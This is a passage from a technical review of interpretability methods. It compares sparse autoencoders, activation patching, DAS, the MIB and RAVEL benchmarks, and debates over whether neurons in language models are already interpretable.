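The SAE with 4 active latents matched all 22 features, with a median ablation specificity of 168.8. Two of its latents were causally inert despite similarities above 0.9999. They never activated when their feature was present, so zeroing them changed nothing. In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 paired latents (77%) were inert. The abstract describes this 77% as a share of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold, but it is a share of all 22 pairs, and SAEs with this setting matched only about 11% of the features. The main text identifies only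 one of the 17 as passing, with a similarity of 0.92.

Bal later retrained both SAEs with a fully deterministic procedure, which led to different weights. The good SAE again matched all 22 features, two of them with inert latents. The poor SAE now matched 18, three of them with inert latents. Its results changed so much between runs that neither rate is strong evidence about poor SAEs in general. Similarity also predicted specificity less well in the poor SAE, with a correlation of 0.47 against 0.86 in the good one, though each correlation is based on only about 20 pairs.

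The inert latents in the good SAE are more informative, because Bal found out why they occur. The network had stored features 1 and 8 as opposite directions along one axis, and the SAE had learned a single latent for that axis. Its ReLU passes only positive values, so the latent activated whenever feature 1 was present and never for feature 8. Its direction matches both features almost perfectly if the sign is ignored. All five inert matches in the main run of the re-audit arose this way. A matching rule that accounted for sign would have rejected them without any intervention, so the problem is less cosine similarity itself than how Bal, like many others, applied it.

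Forcing the same latent to a negative value raised feature 8's output with a specificity of 310. The decoder can therefore produce a feature that the encoder can't detect. An interchange intervention can't set the latent to a negative value, because it inserts only values that the encoder produces on some input. When the base input contains feature 1 and the source input contains feature 8, patching the latent changes it from a positive value to zero. This removes feature 1 without inserting feature 8, whereas swapping the whole hidden vector does both.

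### Finding a concept without being able to change it alone

Bal's features occurred independently of each other, which concepts in ordinary text rarely do. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that an SAE with too few active latents per input mixes correlated features into its latents, whether the features are perpendicular or overlap slightly. The sign of the correlation determines how the SAE mixes them.

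Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, studied correlated concepts in two language models, Pythia-70M and Google's Gemma-2-2B. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences, each labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. To correlate two values, such as positive sentiment and science, they increased the share of sentences containing both in the SAEs' training data. They left the language models unchanged.

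The comparison included ReLU SAEs, TopK SAEs, sparse shift autoencoders and SpADE, a type of SAE that makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged. It also included public SAEs trained on ordinary text, single neurons, and linear probes, which learn each concept from labels. For every concept value, the researchers found the latent whose activity correlated most with the label, then averaged these correlations into one score per method.

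Probes scored highest until the correlation between the two concept values reached 0.9. The scores of probes and SpADE held steady up to a correlation of 0.5, and those of sparse shift autoencoders up to 1. In every SAE, most latents were informative about only one concept, but each concept was spread over several latents. A classifier typically needed about ten latents to reach its best accuracy.

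Given these results, one would expect changing a latent to leave other concepts alone, even if it affected its own only weakly. To test this, Mueller and colleagues set the latent most correlated with a concept value to five times its highest activity in the training data. They added the reconstruction error back and used probes on the model's last layer to measure how much the log-odds of every concept value changed. A latent's selectivity is the change in its target's log-odds divided by the sum of the changes for the values of all other concepts.

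Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the ReLU, TopK and sparse shift SAEs, so the side effects together were generally larger than the intended effect. However, the intended effect was roughly two to seven times as large as a typical side effect. The four concepts have 11 values between them, so each total includes seven to nine side effects, and a latent that affected every value equally would score only 0.11 to 0.14. Stronger correlation in the training data had no consistent influence on selectivity. As the correlation rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the TopK SAE's selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53 on Pythia but rose from 0.45 to 0.67 on Gemma.

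When the researchers steered two latents at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98, so interactions between latents don't explain the side effects. Effects can add up this way even when each latent changes several concepts. Suppose one latent raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 4 and of past tense by 2, while another raises them by 1 and 3. Steering both latents then raises each log-odds by 5. The rules for an intervention algebra require only that edits to different latents don't interfere with one another, so latents can satisfy them even if every edit changes several concepts.

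The experiment may overstate the side effects of ordinary patching. Steering latents to five times their highest observed activity pushes the hidden vector far outside its usual range, unlike swapping in a value from another input. The SAE may also contain more selective latents than the ones Mueller and colleagues steered. They cite earlier evidence that the latents that best detect a concept in the input barely overlap with the ones that control it in the output.

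### Dictionaries built from labels

An earlier study, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, constructed a reference answer inside GPT-2 small. It used sentences like the apple prompt. Three attributes describe each prompt: the name to predict, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. For every value of an attribute, the researchers computed a vector

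u(value) = average activation over prompts with that value − average activation over all prompts,

where the activation is, for instance, the output of one attention head. The overall average plus three such vectors approximates the activation on any prompt. To replace "Mary" with "Anna", one subtracts u(Mary) and adds u(Anna).

The researchers compared each edit with an ordinary patch that copied the whole activation from a prompt with the other value. The model made the same prediction after the edit as after the patch more than 80% of the time. The researchers thus used patching as the standard for evaluating the supervised dictionary, and used the dictionary to estimate how well an SAE could be expected to do.

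They did not assume that any SAE latent stood for a name. For each prompt, an algorithm chose which latents to remove and which to add to bring the activation as close as possible to its counterpart from the other prompt. In SAEs trained on the task's own prompts, two to six changes could alter the order attribute and, to a small extent, the name to predict. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 changes or more, and these edits often discarded nearly everything the SAE had reconstructed. These general SAEs performed about as well as SAEs trained on the task with fixed, random decoder directions. Yet many of their latents had accurate descriptions in terms of the task, such as a particular name in a particular position.

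In one attention head, what SAE training favours conflicts directly with what patching measures. The head uses both the name to predict and the repeated name, and ablating either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Across a wide range of training settings, SAEs found latents for many of the names to predict but for few of the repeated names, whose vectors were slightly shorter. Makelov and colleagues call this effect feature occlusion and reproduced it in toy models. The effect fits Tang and colleagues' result that the SAE loss weights a feature by its squared strength, whatever its effect on the output.

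These were early SAEs, and the researchers did not tune them thoroughly, so the scores are a poor guide to what current SAEs can do. More recent work uses more known features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial hidden vectors made from more than 16,000 features, with correlations, hierarchies and unequal frequencies. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses it to check whether popular SAE scores reflect how well SAEs recover the true features. It measures how similar decoder directions are to the true directions, and whether a latent is active on the same inputs as its feature. The inert latents in Bal's audit show why both measures are necessary.

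*SynthSAEBench* also reports that pursuit SAEs reach lower reconstruction error by exploiting overlap between features, without learning the true features. The benchmark generates the hidden vectors directly and has no later layers that use them, so it can test whether an SAE recovers features but not how patching them changes a model's output.

### A patch that works for the wrong reason

In the study of names, an ordinary patch served as the standard of correctness. But when a researcher patches along a direction found by training, as DAS does, the right output can come about in the wrong way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that has three hidden units and simply copies its input x:

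h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third passes the input to the output.

With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output of 5. Patching either of the other units alone leaves the output at 1. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes those two units. The source minus the base is (4, 0, 4), and its component along this direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding that component to the base gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch passes the test without changing the third unit, which carries the signal. The idle gender neuron in *Parasite Features* worked the same way.

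Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for a direction that represents which name comes first, once among the neurons of the layer-8 MLP block and once in the hidden vector after that layer. The MLP block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the hidden vector, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activations can't affect anything downstream. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. A value above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

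| What the patch replaces | Inside the MLP block | Hidden vector after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part is whatever the output weights cancel in the MLP block, and whatever the three attention heads that copy the name can't read in the hidden vector. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole block slightly strengthens the correct answer. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, since the test used new names, objects and sentence templates. The researchers even found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

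### What the reply disputes

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it also rejects directions that everyone considers faithful. In the three-unit network, the output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1). Removing the disconnected part of the third unit's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify the third unit as an illusion too.

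The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one, which gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, which is wrong for this example. But rescaling also gives 5 for the mixed direction, because the network has one output and reads only one direction. Without rescaling, the mixed direction gives 2.6, which is better than the third unit's 1.8. As the reply claims, the test can't pick out the right unit in this network either way. The test is more informative for the MLP block in GPT-2, which has hundreds of outputs.

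In their reply, Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2, where the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They regard this as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit difference can halve without changing the answer, as it does when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is a fair warning about the measure, but the logit difference in this task averages about 3.5, so removing nearly half of it is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to the answer, and that three with effects of this size would reliably change it.

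There is a stronger objection to a second experiment, in which DAS learned directions that changed one fact into another in GPT2-XL, for example changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. Each direction was learned from a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair. Wu and colleagues note that such a direction only has to produce the source's answer and may not work for any other fact.

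The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for the order of the names, they obtained an interchange intervention accuracy of 70% in the hidden vector after layer 8 and 4% inside the MLP block. They also expect directions with a large disconnected part to be common in MLP blocks, but they consider this an ordinary feature of how networks distribute information. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the three-unit network are artificial, since rotating the hidden units turns the mixed direction into the faithful one. They also accept that the MLP block could contain two real signals that normally cancel, but they think this unlikely, partly because random weights produce such directions too. They advise searching in the hidden vector, through which all earlier contributions at that position must pass, and collecting evidence beyond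 the final output.

An SAE would have avoided the mixed direction in the three-unit network. Every hidden vector there is a multiple of (1, 0, 1), so an SAE with low reconstruction error has to write along that direction. Swapping its latent gives (5, 0, 5), which the network produces on the input 5, whereas no input produces (3, 2, 1). But the first and third units are always equal, so only patching them separately shows which one matters, as with sentiment and topic. Each method supplies information here that the other lacks, but they complement each other this neatly only because the second unit never varies.

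### From toy models to large ones

The inert latents show that a latent can have a matching direction and still have no effect, and the three-unit network shows that the right output can come from the wrong route. One counterexample is enough to refute a general rule, so neither result depends on how well the toy resembles a language model.

These experiments provide weaker evidence about rates, because Bal's tests presented one feature at a time and the re-audit used one training run per SAE. Bal also audited a published SAE for GPT-2 small with 83 concepts, each defined by eight prompts about it and eight about other things. Only seven concepts had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.5, and one of those latents was inert. The median ablation specificity was 1.63, compared with 133.8 for the good toy SAE in the re-audit. Bal estimated each concept's direction as the difference between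 two average hidden vectors, so the low score may reflect bad estimates as much as bad latents.

Toy models can be made more realistic while the right features remain known. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) takes its correlations from real text by recording which of the most frequent words occur in each line or paragraph. The features are the words themselves, and they co-occur as they do in the corpus. But researchers still choose the features in advance, and synthetic benchmarks usually assume that hidden vectors are sums of feature directions. If an SAE fails under these conditions, it has failed at the task it was designed for, but success does not show that language models store information in this way.

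Labelled tests on real language models avoid that assumption but cover only concepts people thought to label. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that such tests could undervalue a dictionary that divides the task differently from the labels, so they let an algorithm choose the latents for each edit. They still had to specify which change in the prompt the edit should reproduce.

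## Benchmarks that score both families on the same tasks

When research groups choose their own edits, two methods can get different scores only because the groups asked for different changes. A benchmark fixes the changes in advance. MIB, built by Mueller and colleagues, uses the same pairs of base and source inputs for every method. The choice of source strongly affects what the task tests. If the source for the apple prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, not how it produces the right name.

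MIB has four tasks: sentences like the apple prompt, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt, and ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Some combinations of model and task aren't worth analysing because the model can't do the task, so there is no working mechanism to find. GPT-2 small answers only 3% of the easier science questions correctly, whereas Llama gets 96% of the additions right. For the apple sentences, a private test set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. It should catch the kind of memorisation found in the flexible maps, which could match any algorithm but failed on new names.

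### Scoring a search for components

The first of MIB's two tracks scores methods that rank a network's connections by importance. Researchers keep the top 0.1% of connections, then the top 0.2%, and so on up to all of them, and set the rest to their values from the source input. At each step they compute faithfulness, the ratio that came to 60% in the apple example, and plot it against the share of connections kept.

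Each method gets two scores from this graph. CPR, the area under the curve, rewards circuits that perform the task well. CMD, the area between the curve and 1, penalises any departure from the full network. A circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer might reach a faithfulness of 1.2, which raises CPR but counts as an error of 0.2 in CMD. Mueller and colleagues suggest CPR for finding the parts that help a behaviour, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including the parts that work against the behaviour.

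Both areas give small circuits little weight, because circuits with at most a tenth of the connections take up only a tenth of the horizontal axis. A method that raised faithfulness by 0.5 only at the 1% size would add less than 0.004 to its CPR, even though a circuit that small is much easier to study than one containing half the network.

Attribution and mask-optimisation methods scored best. Attribution methods use gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches at once, and mask optimisation trains a weight for each component or connection. Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model, so Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit and checked how well each method ranked that circuit's connections above the rest.

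This track compares ways of choosing which components to patch, typically attention heads and MLP blocks. The second track includes SAEs.

### Swapping a carried digit

In the second track, the goal is to find where the network stores one variable from an algorithm for the task. For addition, the variable can be the carry. In 17 + 25, the ones digits sum to 12, so the algorithm writes 2 and carries 1. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0.

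1. The researcher supplies a featurizer for one layer and token position, and selects the features that are supposed to hold the carry.
2. She runs the network on the base input, 17 + 25, and the source input, 30 + 47, and converts both hidden vectors to features.
3. She copies the selected features from source to base, converts the result back to a hidden vector and lets the later layers finish.
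4. She compares the network's answer with the algorithm's. With the carry set to 0, the algorithm adds 1 and 2 in the tens column, keeps the 2 in the ones column and returns 32.

The benchmark measures interchange intervention accuracy over many such pairs. If a patch transfers nothing relevant, the answer stays at 42. If it transfers everything, as when the whole hidden vector is swapped near the end of the network, the answer becomes the source's 77. The answer is 32 only if the patch transfers the carry and little else.

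The table has two variables, one from the science questions and one from addition. Each score is a percentage averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Features | Answer to an easy ARC question, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 (94) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 82 (99) | 47 (58) |
| Selected SAE latents | 70 (89) | 38 (55) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS works best and that SAE features are no better than neurons, which here means single entries of the hidden vector. The averages support this ordering, but at the best layers for the ARC answer, selected neurons reach 99% and DAS only 94%. Any set of entries spans a subspace that a rotation with enough dimensions can also pick out, so the lower DAS score must come from training or from using too few dimensions.

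The ARC answer is also easy to move in late layers. Once the hidden vector at the last token holds the answer, swapping the whole vector should give the source's answer, which is the algorithm's expected output. Interchange intervention accuracy doesn't depend on how many features a patch moves, so selecting nearly every entry wouldn't lower the score. On the carry, that selection would score 77, much higher than any of the three methods.

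The carry scores can't be judged without a baseline. If half the source inputs had the same carry as their base inputs, a patch that did nothing would be scored as correct on that half whenever the network added correctly. A score of 54% therefore doesn't mean that the patch changed the carry in 54% of cases.

### What the SAE row compares

SAE training finds the latents without labels, and a second procedure then selects among them by how well interchange interventions on the task succeed. The neurons go through the same kind of selection, so the difference between the two rows isolates the effect of using the SAE's coordinates. The SAE scores 12 points lower than the neurons on the ARC answer and 9 points lower on the carry. At the best layers, the gaps are 10 and 3 points.

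DAS uses different coordinates from the SAE row and also trains its features on the task. Its lead therefore comes partly from supervision, and an SAE trained without the task could hardly be expected to match it. But the SAE's score also benefits from supervision, because a researcher without the carry hypothesis wouldn't have known which latents to select. Even the 38% therefore overstates what a researcher would learn about carrying from an SAE alone.

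Reconstruction error puts the SAE at a further disadvantage, since using neurons directly introduces none. A selection procedure also has many more latents than neurons to choose from, which gives it more ways to fit the training pairs by chance.

### Reasons for a low score

MIB can rank SAE latents below neurons, which shows that one framework can score both. The low rank is evidence about how those latents perform on those tasks, and the framework could be sound regardless of which method ranks last.

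The SAE may have scored low on the carry because its latents don't represent it, because the selection missed the right latents, or because reconstruction error interfered. The network may also not use a carry variable to add, which would explain why every row is low. *Parasite Features* found signs of this in Llama 3.1 8B, which added almost as well without the plane in which a carry patch worked. If Llama adds without this variable, the correct score is low. A featurizer that reached 95% would still rank first on a leaderboard, but it might have reached that score by combining an idle direction with an active one.

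The framework would fail if, for example, changing the source inputs reversed the ranking of the same featurizers and nothing in the theory explained why.

Besides a shared vocabulary, MIB gives researchers a reason to start from neurons rather than SAE latents on tasks like these, which neither patching nor SAE training provides alone. That reason comes from running the patches, and researchers could not have predicted from the definition of causal abstraction that neurons would outperform SAE latents.

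### Comparisons that came before

The earlier benchmark *RAVEL* had directly addressed the answer variable's weakness, which is that a patch can succeed by moving too much. Suppose an edit should change the country a model associates with Paris from France to Japan. The model should then name Japan as the country but still say that people in Paris speak French. *RAVEL* scores both results and averages them. Swapping the whole hidden vector passes the first test and fails the second, so it can't score much above 50%. A version of DAS trained on both goals at once scored highest on *RAVEL* in Llama 2 7B.

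A different comparison, by Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, treats several methods as an encoder and a decoder. With x for the hidden vector, D for a table with one column per feature, and σ for a function such as ReLU that some of the methods apply, the encoder and decoder are

z = σ(xD)

x̂ = zD⁻¹.

An SAE already has this form. A linear probe is a table with a single column, trained on labels. The logit lens applies the weights that turn the final hidden vector into token scores at an earlier layer, so every feature is a token. The tuned lens first applies a learned linear correction. Neither lens has its own decoder, so the researchers used a pseudoinverse as the decoder for each. A pseudoinverse is the closest equivalent to an inverse for a table that isn't square.

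To edit a feature in a lens or an SAE, the researchers set it to a chosen multiple of the largest feature value and decoded the result. They then had the model continue 210 open-ended prompts, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished". An edit succeeded if the text reflected the feature, for instance by mentioning Paris. They also used Llama 3.1 8B to grade the text's coherence, because an edit that turns every reply into "Paris Paris Paris" counts as a success but makes the model useless.

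In tests across four models, the lenses did better than SAEs and probes on simple, concrete topics. All the methods often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the SAE results largely to wrong labels. If a latent labeled "references to Paris" instead makes the model talk more about hotels, the intervention counts as a failure, even though the latent may have a consistent effect. The measure also favors the lenses because their features are the tokens that the test looks for.

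The winning method's readings make poor causal variables. Llama 2 7B has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens but hidden vectors of only 4,096 entries. If a researcher raises one token's reading by δ, decodes the result into a hidden vector and reads it again, the reading has risen by at most 0.13δ on average over tokens, because decoding compresses 32,000 readings into 4,096 dimensions (4,096/32,000 ≈ 0.13). Other tokens' readings also change. An edit can therefore steer the text successfully without setting the reading to the value the researcher chose.

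Bhalla and colleagues left activation patching out of the comparison because of its reported limits in practical uses such as model editing. Their framework scores SAEs by intervention, but the researcher chooses the inserted values instead of taking them from another input. AxBench, a steering benchmark that appeared soon afterwards, independently produced similar results. *Methodological disaster zone* summarises its finding on SAEs as a failure to match even simple baselines. SAEs did badly on both steering and MIB, although the two kinds of score measure different things. A direction can be good for making a network talk about Paris without being the one it uses to recall where the Eiffel Tower is.

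### The claim that neurons are already readable

In MIB, a neuron is an entry of the hidden vector, but the term is also used for the units inside MLP blocks. Each of these units computes a number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed vector w to the hidden vector. In recent language models the activation can be negative as well as positive, so the unit can push the hidden vector in either of two directions, w or −w, called its poles.

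In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that most of these units are understandable as they are. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped make the original case that neurons are polysemantic. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, while about 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

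Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model. It responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers took as a sign that the network packed unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

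Where a neuron does have several meanings, he attributes most of them to growth during training. A language-model neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains the letters "iy". These meanings are related through the neuron's history, whereas superposition would put meanings in the same neuron because they rarely occur at the same time.

The essay also reports that changing InceptionV1's architecture, while keeping its size and training data the same, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. With less room, the retrained networks learned broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This conflicts with toy models, which suggest that a network short of dimensions will store unrelated features together. However, the InceptionV1 result comes from image models,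 while the toy result applies to any features that are rare enough.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% is a loose estimate. It depends partly on whether weak activations count, because they bring in more meanings. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats. The figure also depends on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. In smaller sets that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures.

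Counting by poles can also hide one form of superposition, so a high share of clean poles doesn't rule it out. Elhage and colleagues' toy network stored four features in two dimensions as two pairs of opposites. If those dimensions lined up with two neurons, each of the four poles would represent exactly one feature, and an audit would find no mixtures even though the network had stored twice as many features as it had neurons.

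The jump from earlier figures is smaller than it looks. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. thezvi, a newsletter writer who considers the essay important but overhyped, points out that 1.7% and 90% don't measure the same thing. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. It reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with newer AI tools and found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, and the changes in tools and in what counts as one meaning matter far more.

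### How Goodfire tested descriptions of neurons

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes a fuller method but studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks.

To test how many activations matter, the researchers first ablated the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in the chosen blocks on each token, leaving 320 of 4,096 in each layer. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier components drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these small circuits into modes, each corresponding to one role. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. This is a stricter test than finding a theme in the passages that activate a neuron, because it also considers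 how later components use the neuron's output.

AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways. A judge model given only the description predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task easy. A harder test used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. These predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

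That second test is a form of activation patching in which the replacement value comes from an English sentence. The interpretability score that Cunningham and colleagues used for SAE latents measures only how well predicted activity correlates with real activity. Restoring the model's performance shows that the prediction captures the part of the activity that later layers need. However, the 73% covers strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues found weaker ones harder to describe. They also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

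Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons write as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program and a Gospel's author. It adds "John" in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Rarely contributing two concepts at once is a weaker property than having one meaning overall, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different inputs.

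### Doubts about the claim

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said the essay was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times reports that he also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron that looks harmless could play another role in combination with others.

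The dispute over definitions is hard to settle by counting more neurons, because a unit can meet one definition and fail another. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several meanings of "monosemantic" in current research, including responding to a coherent set of inputs, having a short description and playing a single causal role. The "John" neuron doesn't respond to a coherent set of inputs but arguably plays a single causal role. An SAE latent with an excellent label meets the first criterion but fails the last if it has no effect on the output.

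*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports two further criticisms. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work. This can be true even if 90% of poles have a main job, because knowing what each part responds to is a small fraction of knowing how millions of parts interact.

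The most direct test so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), concerns the sparsity result. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. As Google's Gemma 3 models grow from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That number rose with model size in all four families that don't use mixture-of-experts. A person explaining one prediction would therefore have more neurons to consider in a bigger model, even if each had a clearer meaning.

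The same post questions whether mixture-of-experts neurons are selective on their own. In two such models, much of their apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sent similar tokens to the same block. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends less on the token, or tested the 90% figure.

### What readable neurons would mean for SAEs

The usual argument for training an SAE is that a network's own units are uninterpretable. If most MLP neurons have one main function, researchers can skip the SAE and avoid several of the problems described so far. Neurons have no reconstruction error, and they don't depend on an SAE's random seed.

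Neurons also provide a decomposition of the same form as an SAE's, in which every earlier neuron at a token position contributes its activation times its vector w. This decomposition is exact, but it leaves the attention outputs undivided and has far more active terms than an SAE's. SAEs could still be useful for dividing those outputs, or for summarising many thousands of terms in a few dozen.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. It found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on the subject-verb agreement benchmark of Marks and colleagues. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but they were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

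None of these results shows that single neurons correspond to the variables of an algorithm. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. Addition could work the same way, with many interpretable neurons each handling a narrow range of sums and none representing the carry alone. A researcher would then still need DAS or a trained selection to find the right group. MIB's existing scores don't show whether MLP neurons would capture such variables better than SAE latents, because the neurons it tests are entries of the hidden vector. Comparing the two would require applying the same selection procedure to both, on the same pairs of inputs.

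If neurons scored best, causal abstraction would need no revision, because neurons are already variables in the network. The feature-decomposition view would still describe how researchers divide a hidden vector, but a learned dictionary would no longer be the natural place to start.

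## Studies that patch sparse autoencoder latents

Many researchers use SAEs and patching in sequence. They use the SAE to find units, then patch each unit to measure what it does. When this works, it shows that the two methods are compatible. It would be evidence for a single framework only if it did more, such as using what the SAE learned from ordinary text to predict the results of patches that nobody has run yet.

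### Estimating every patch at once

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for the token embeddings of Pythia-70M and for the attention output, MLP output and hidden vector at each of its six layers. For Gemma-2-2B they used public SAEs. For each SAE, they treated every latent and the reconstruction error as separate components to patch.

Pythia-70M alone has about 620,000 latents per token position on this scheme. Most are inactive on any one pair of prompts, but patching the rest one at a time would still be slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from slopes:

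effect of a ≈ (slope of m with respect to a, at the base input) × (a_source − a_base).

Estimating the effect of patching every component takes only two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. The estimate is accurate if the metric changes at a constant rate between a component's original and patched values. Suppose instead that the metric is the square of a latent's activity, and the patch raises that activity from 0 to 2. The true effect is 4, but the slope at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. Integrated gradients, a slower method, averages the slope at ten points along the way and gives 4.4. Marks and colleagues found the simple estimate accurate except in the first MLP block and the early hidden vectors, where it was too low, so they used integrated gradients.

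At a single layer, the simple estimates add up in an orderly way. Let g be the gradient of the metric with respect to the hidden vector. The slope for latent j is then vⱼ·g, the slope along its decoder direction, and summing over all the latents and the error gives

Σⱼ (zⱼ of source − zⱼ of base)(vⱼ·g) + (ε of source − ε of base)·g = (h_source − h_base)·g.

The right-hand side is the estimated effect of patching the whole hidden vector, so an SAE divides that effect among its latents and its error. The equation holds for any set of directions, including random ones, because the error makes up the difference. The two methods are therefore compatible whatever the SAE has learned, but it takes experiments to find out whether a few latents in a trained SAE account for most of the effect.

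### What a hundred latents explain

Marks and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement, with pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They kept the components with the largest estimated effects and set the rest to their average values. About 100 components accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 for most of Gemma-2-2B's. They needed about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half the performance.

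These counts favor the SAE because a reconstruction error in Pythia-70M counts as one component, even though it is a vector of 512 numbers. Marks and colleagues acknowledged that this makes the comparison unfair and repeated it without the errors. Leaving out the errors of the attention and MLP outputs did limited harm, but leaving out those of the hidden vectors severely disrupted the model. The result also depends on what counts as a neuron. Marks and colleagues use the term for entries of hidden vectors and of component outputs, whereas the 100 neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* were units inside MLP blocks.

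The reverse test, which ablates the circuit's components, is more convincing. Ablating only a few of them eliminated the model's performance, even with every reconstruction error left in place. Getting the same effect with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. So the latents in the circuit carry information that the errors cannot replace.

Some of the circuits can also be interpreted. For sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees have", both models use latents that detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and others that detect where the relative clause begins and ends. The relative-clause latents help carry the subject's number past "teacher" to the verb. To make Pythia's circuit small enough to label by hand, Marks and colleagues cut it to 86 components, which reduced its faithfulness to 0.21.

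### Removing latents from a classifier

In the most practical result, Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier could fit this data by learning either profession or gender. They traced a circuit of 67 latents in Pythia-70M, read passages on which each latent was active, and set to zero the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession.

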